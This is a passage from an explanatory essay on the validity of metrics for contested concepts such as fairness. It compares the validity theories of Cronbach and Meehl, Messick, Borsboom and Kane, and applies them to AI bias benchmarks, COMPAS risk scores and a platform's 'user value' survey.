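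Truong and colleagues used the questions to compare three metrics for stereotyping in generated text. "Marked Persons" counts the words that set one group's descriptions apart from another's. "Counterfactual Sentiment Bias" compares how positive the generated texts are when prompts differ in one detail, such as whether a friend is a baker or an accountant. "Psycholinguistic Norms" scores the emotions in a text using psychologists' ratings of words.

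All three metrics are meant to measure stereotyping, but they measure different things. Patronizing praise can get a good sentiment score and still demean someone. The metrics' scales also can't sensibly be combined, and none includes a threshold for an acceptable difference. Truong and colleagues point out that a chatbot that produces offensive text 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not as a mental health service.

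The metrics also assume that no characteristic justifies a difference. This assumption is easy to defend for race, but less so for occupation, which two of the three metrics treat the same way. A story about a janitor's day might reasonably mention tiredness more often than one about an office worker's. To answer the third question, an evaluator would have had to decide whether such a difference counts as stereotyping.

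Evaluators cannot use the framework to determine which answers are right, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the fairness of outcomes, so it leaves out complaints about procedure, such as a company's failure to consult the people its system describes. But critics can use it to identify which assumption they reject.

### Four accounts of validity

Researchers disagree about the concept of validity too. According to *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, the 2014 standards of three American professional associations in education and psychology emphasize both how people interpret scores and how they use them. Some theorists think this is a mistake, and which side a theorist takes affects what they would say about a contested concept.

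Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observable things. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores behave as the laws about anxiety predict.

The history of temperature suggests that a metric can be valid without fully agreeing with the accepted standard. People first judged heat by touch, and early thermometers agreed with touch only roughly. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly the same reading whenever samples of the same material melted. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. We now trust a thermometer over our hands. If validity only meant agreement with an accepted standard, thermometers could never have replaced touch as the standard.

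The main objection is that few concepts outside physics have such precise laws. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that an incomplete network of laws leaves a construct's meaning vague. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

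In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking others, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring two constructs with the same name.

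### Do consequences belong to validity?

For Messick, validity was one overall judgment about the meaning and use of scores, including the social consequences.

The best argument for counting consequences as part of validity is that harm can reveal a fault in the metric that other tests missed. Suppose a school uses a science test to place students, and the test puts fluent readers in advanced science and keeps poor readers out. Unexpected failures in both groups may show that the test depends too much on reading. Messick was mainly concerned with harm caused by a flaw in the measurement, such as an omitted part of the construct, and did not think that every bad consequence makes a test invalid. Jacobs and Wallach set no such limit when they ask whether using a metric compromises people's values.

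Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this makes "validity" cover two incompatible concerns: whether the evidence supports what people say a score means, and whether it supports what they do with the score. Suppose a blood test detects a disease almost perfectly, and an insurer uses it to refuse cover to sick people. The refusals may be wrong, but they are not evidence that the test misses the disease or detects something else. If critics called the test invalid, the insurer could even answer them more easily, by proving that the test was accurate.

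What a metric means is easier to separate from how it should be used when the concept is a disease than when it is fairness or teacher effectiveness. Defining an effective teacher as one who raises test scores, for example, requires a judgment about what schools are for. Separating meaning from use therefore keeps the consequences of using a metric out of the assessment of its validity, but values still enter through the definition of the concept.

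### An attribute that causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, validity doesn't depend on the consequences of using the test or on its correlations with other measures.

This account usefully separates measuring something from correlating with it. The number of people carrying umbrellas may track rainfall well, but a rain gauge works because rain fills it. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores. For the wordy science test, researchers would study how pupils get from reading a question to choosing an answer, instead of collecting more correlations.

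The main objection is that researchers often can't show that the attribute exists. In *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, McCullough (2017) notes that for some devices, the attribute clearly exists and changes the reading. For others, the attribute exists but may not be what changes the reading. For a third group, it is unclear whether the attribute exists. Many useful constructs could be in that third group. A shop can use a survey of customer satisfaction to improve its service without knowing whether satisfaction is a single attribute that all its customers share.

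Contested concepts are especially hard to fit into this account. Whether a tool has equal error rates is a fact that researchers can establish by counting errors. But it is much less clear that "fairness" is an additional attribute that causes a fairness score to rise or fall.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people does not show what happens within one person. This limit affects many metrics. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, even though each typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Similarly, people who value a platform more may spend more time on it, even if an extra hour there would be worth nothing to any of them.

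### A defended argument

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) takes the argument-based approach that Freiesleben and Zezulka borrowed for AI benchmarks. On this account, an interpretation or use of scores is valid if the testers have stated it clearly, supported it with appropriate evidence, and avoided doubtful assumptions.

This approach is practical because the evidence only has to match the claim. People who disagree about a concept may also agree on a narrower claim, such as "defendants with this score have a new arrest within two years about 60% of the time".

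The drawback is that a tester can make a claim valid by narrowing it. A company may have strong evidence that users who score high on a survey return more often. If it defends only that claim, its argument could be valid even if the survey has nothing to do with value. The company may still use the word "value" in its advertisements. Kane would count that broader claim as invalid without further evidence, but someone has to notice that the company is making it. Cizek's distinction between meaning and use also applies here, because "valid" is used for both conclusions and decisions.

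### When the parts make up the concept

The causal account is especially hard to apply to composite constructs, because their indicators make up the concept rather than being caused by it. In 1991, Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox explained why researchers should not judge indicators that make up a concept by the same rules as indicators caused by it.

Several thermometers in one room respond to the same temperature:

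reading = temperature + error

If one thermometer disagrees with the rest, something is probably wrong with it. Removing a thermometer makes the average less precise but doesn't change what it measures. Socioeconomic status works the other way round:

status = a × income + b × education + c × occupation

Income contributes to a person's status rather than resulting from it. The parts of status, such as income and education, also need not correlate. In a country where professors earned less than plumbers, the two might be unrelated, but both could still contribute to status. If researchers leave out education, they are measuring a different concept.

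Researchers who find a low correlation between indicators have to know whether the indicators are meant to measure the same thing, like two thermometers, or different parts of a composite. The low correlation counts against the indicators only in the first case. This is why Desai and colleagues hesitated to conclude from conflicting results that AI bias benchmarks were badly made.

The parts of a composite also need weights. Suppose one person scores 80 for income and 40 for education, and another scores 40 and 80. If income counts for 70% of status and education for 30%, the first person scores 68 and the second 52. If the weights are reversed, the second person ranks higher. Researchers can't determine which weights to use by measuring income and education more precisely, so people who disagree about what status is may disagree about the weights.

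If composite constructs don't cause their indicators, an index of socioeconomic status fails the test Borsboom and colleagues set. A defender of the causal account could reply that researchers measure income and education separately, and that the index only summarizes the results. This reply is consistent, but it means nobody measures socioeconomic status, even though a good index of it can predict people's health. A defender could also look for effects of status, such as how respectfully strangers treat someone, and use those as indicators. But respect may be only part of what researchers mean by status.

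Fairness could also be a composite. Someone might think a fair risk score needs both equal error rates across groups and scores that mean the same thing in each group. When base rates differ between groups, improving one often makes the other worse, so the two could be negatively correlated across tools even if neither is a bad indicator. The person would then have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

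### One metric, four verdicts

The four accounts can lead to different conclusions about whether the same metric is valid. Suppose a video platform asks a random sample of viewers whether a video was worth their time, and reports the average answer each month as "user value". The answers agree well with answers to a question about enjoyment but, as in Meta's study, do not predict who will return the next day. The platform uses the average to choose between two rankings.

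| Account | Verdict on the "user value" score |
|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Unclear until the platform says how value relates to enjoyment and returning |
| Messick | Depends on the evidence and on how the chosen ranking affects users |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Valid for a feeling that the time was well spent, if that feeling exists and causes the answers |
| Kane | Valid for a claim about which ranking viewers rate higher, but not for a claim that users are better off |

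Now suppose the platform starts using individual answers to find dissatisfied users and show them advertisements for gambling. The question, the answers and the feelings behind them have not changed, so the metric's validity would not change under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, or under Cronbach and Meehl's unless users began to answer differently. Messick would have to reconsider the judgment in light of the harm, and Kane's approach would require a new argument for the new use. All of them could agree that the platform should stop, but only some would call this a problem of validity.

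Users may disagree about what makes a video worth their time. Some may answer according to how much they enjoyed it, and others according to whether they learned anything. Under the causal account, the average would then not reflect any single attribute. Cronbach and Meehl would probably see two constructs that needed separate scores. A narrow claim in Kane's sense could still be valid, since the platform can report that more viewers thought a video was worth their time. Someone following Messick would also consider who loses out if, for example, most users answer according to enjoyment and the platform drops educational videos.

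If value combines enjoyment, learning and contact with friends, one question about time may be a poor substitute for measuring each part. The platform could combine the parts into an index and defend it as an argument for a particular decision. Under the causal account, the platform could claim to have measured the parts but not value itself.

Kane's account is the easiest to apply when the platform is choosing between two rankings, because it can state the decision and look for evidence that bears on it. The causal account is a useful check on how the platform describes its score, because it requires the platform to explain what in the viewer's mind produced the answer. A company can show that its score is useful without explaining this.

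### Who gets to fix the concept?

A metric can be valid for one stated understanding of a concept even when people disagree about the concept as a whole. The person who builds the metric often chooses that understanding. Truong and colleagues say that AI researchers and evaluators often have to choose which fairness concerns to measure, and that they tend to do so case by case, without a systematic method.

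Even a cutoff can contain such a choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone. If a court wants to minimize total cost, it should flag anyone whose risk is above this level:

cutoff = 1 ÷ (1 + cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

A ratio of 2.6 gives a cutoff of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. Researchers can estimate some of the costs of crime and detention, but they can't calculate how much a harmless person's freedom should count. A software engineer who sets the cutoff makes that judgment for the court, perhaps without realizing it.

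Truong and colleagues recommend involving the people a system affects, because they may judge the severity of a harm differently from outsiders. Involving them can correct obvious omissions, but they often disagree with one another. Defendants have an interest in fewer false alarms, potential victims have an interest in fewer misses, and many people have reason to fear both. Truong and colleagues also cite research in which members of the public understood the same fairness metric differently depending on the explanation they received. A consultation can therefore produce apparent agreement that would disappear if the organizers described the metric differently.

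Elected bodies have more authority than a company to define a public concept, because voters can replace them. That doesn't make their definition the only reasonable one. The judge set aside Lederman's score without having to decide whether New York's definition of good teaching was right.

When nobody has the authority to choose one definition of a concept, an evaluator can report several measures, each named for what it measures. A report on COMPAS could give the error rates by race and how often people of each race with a given score reoffended, as ProPublica's tables largely did, instead of a single "fairness score". A judge or legislator would then have to say which difference between races they would accept.
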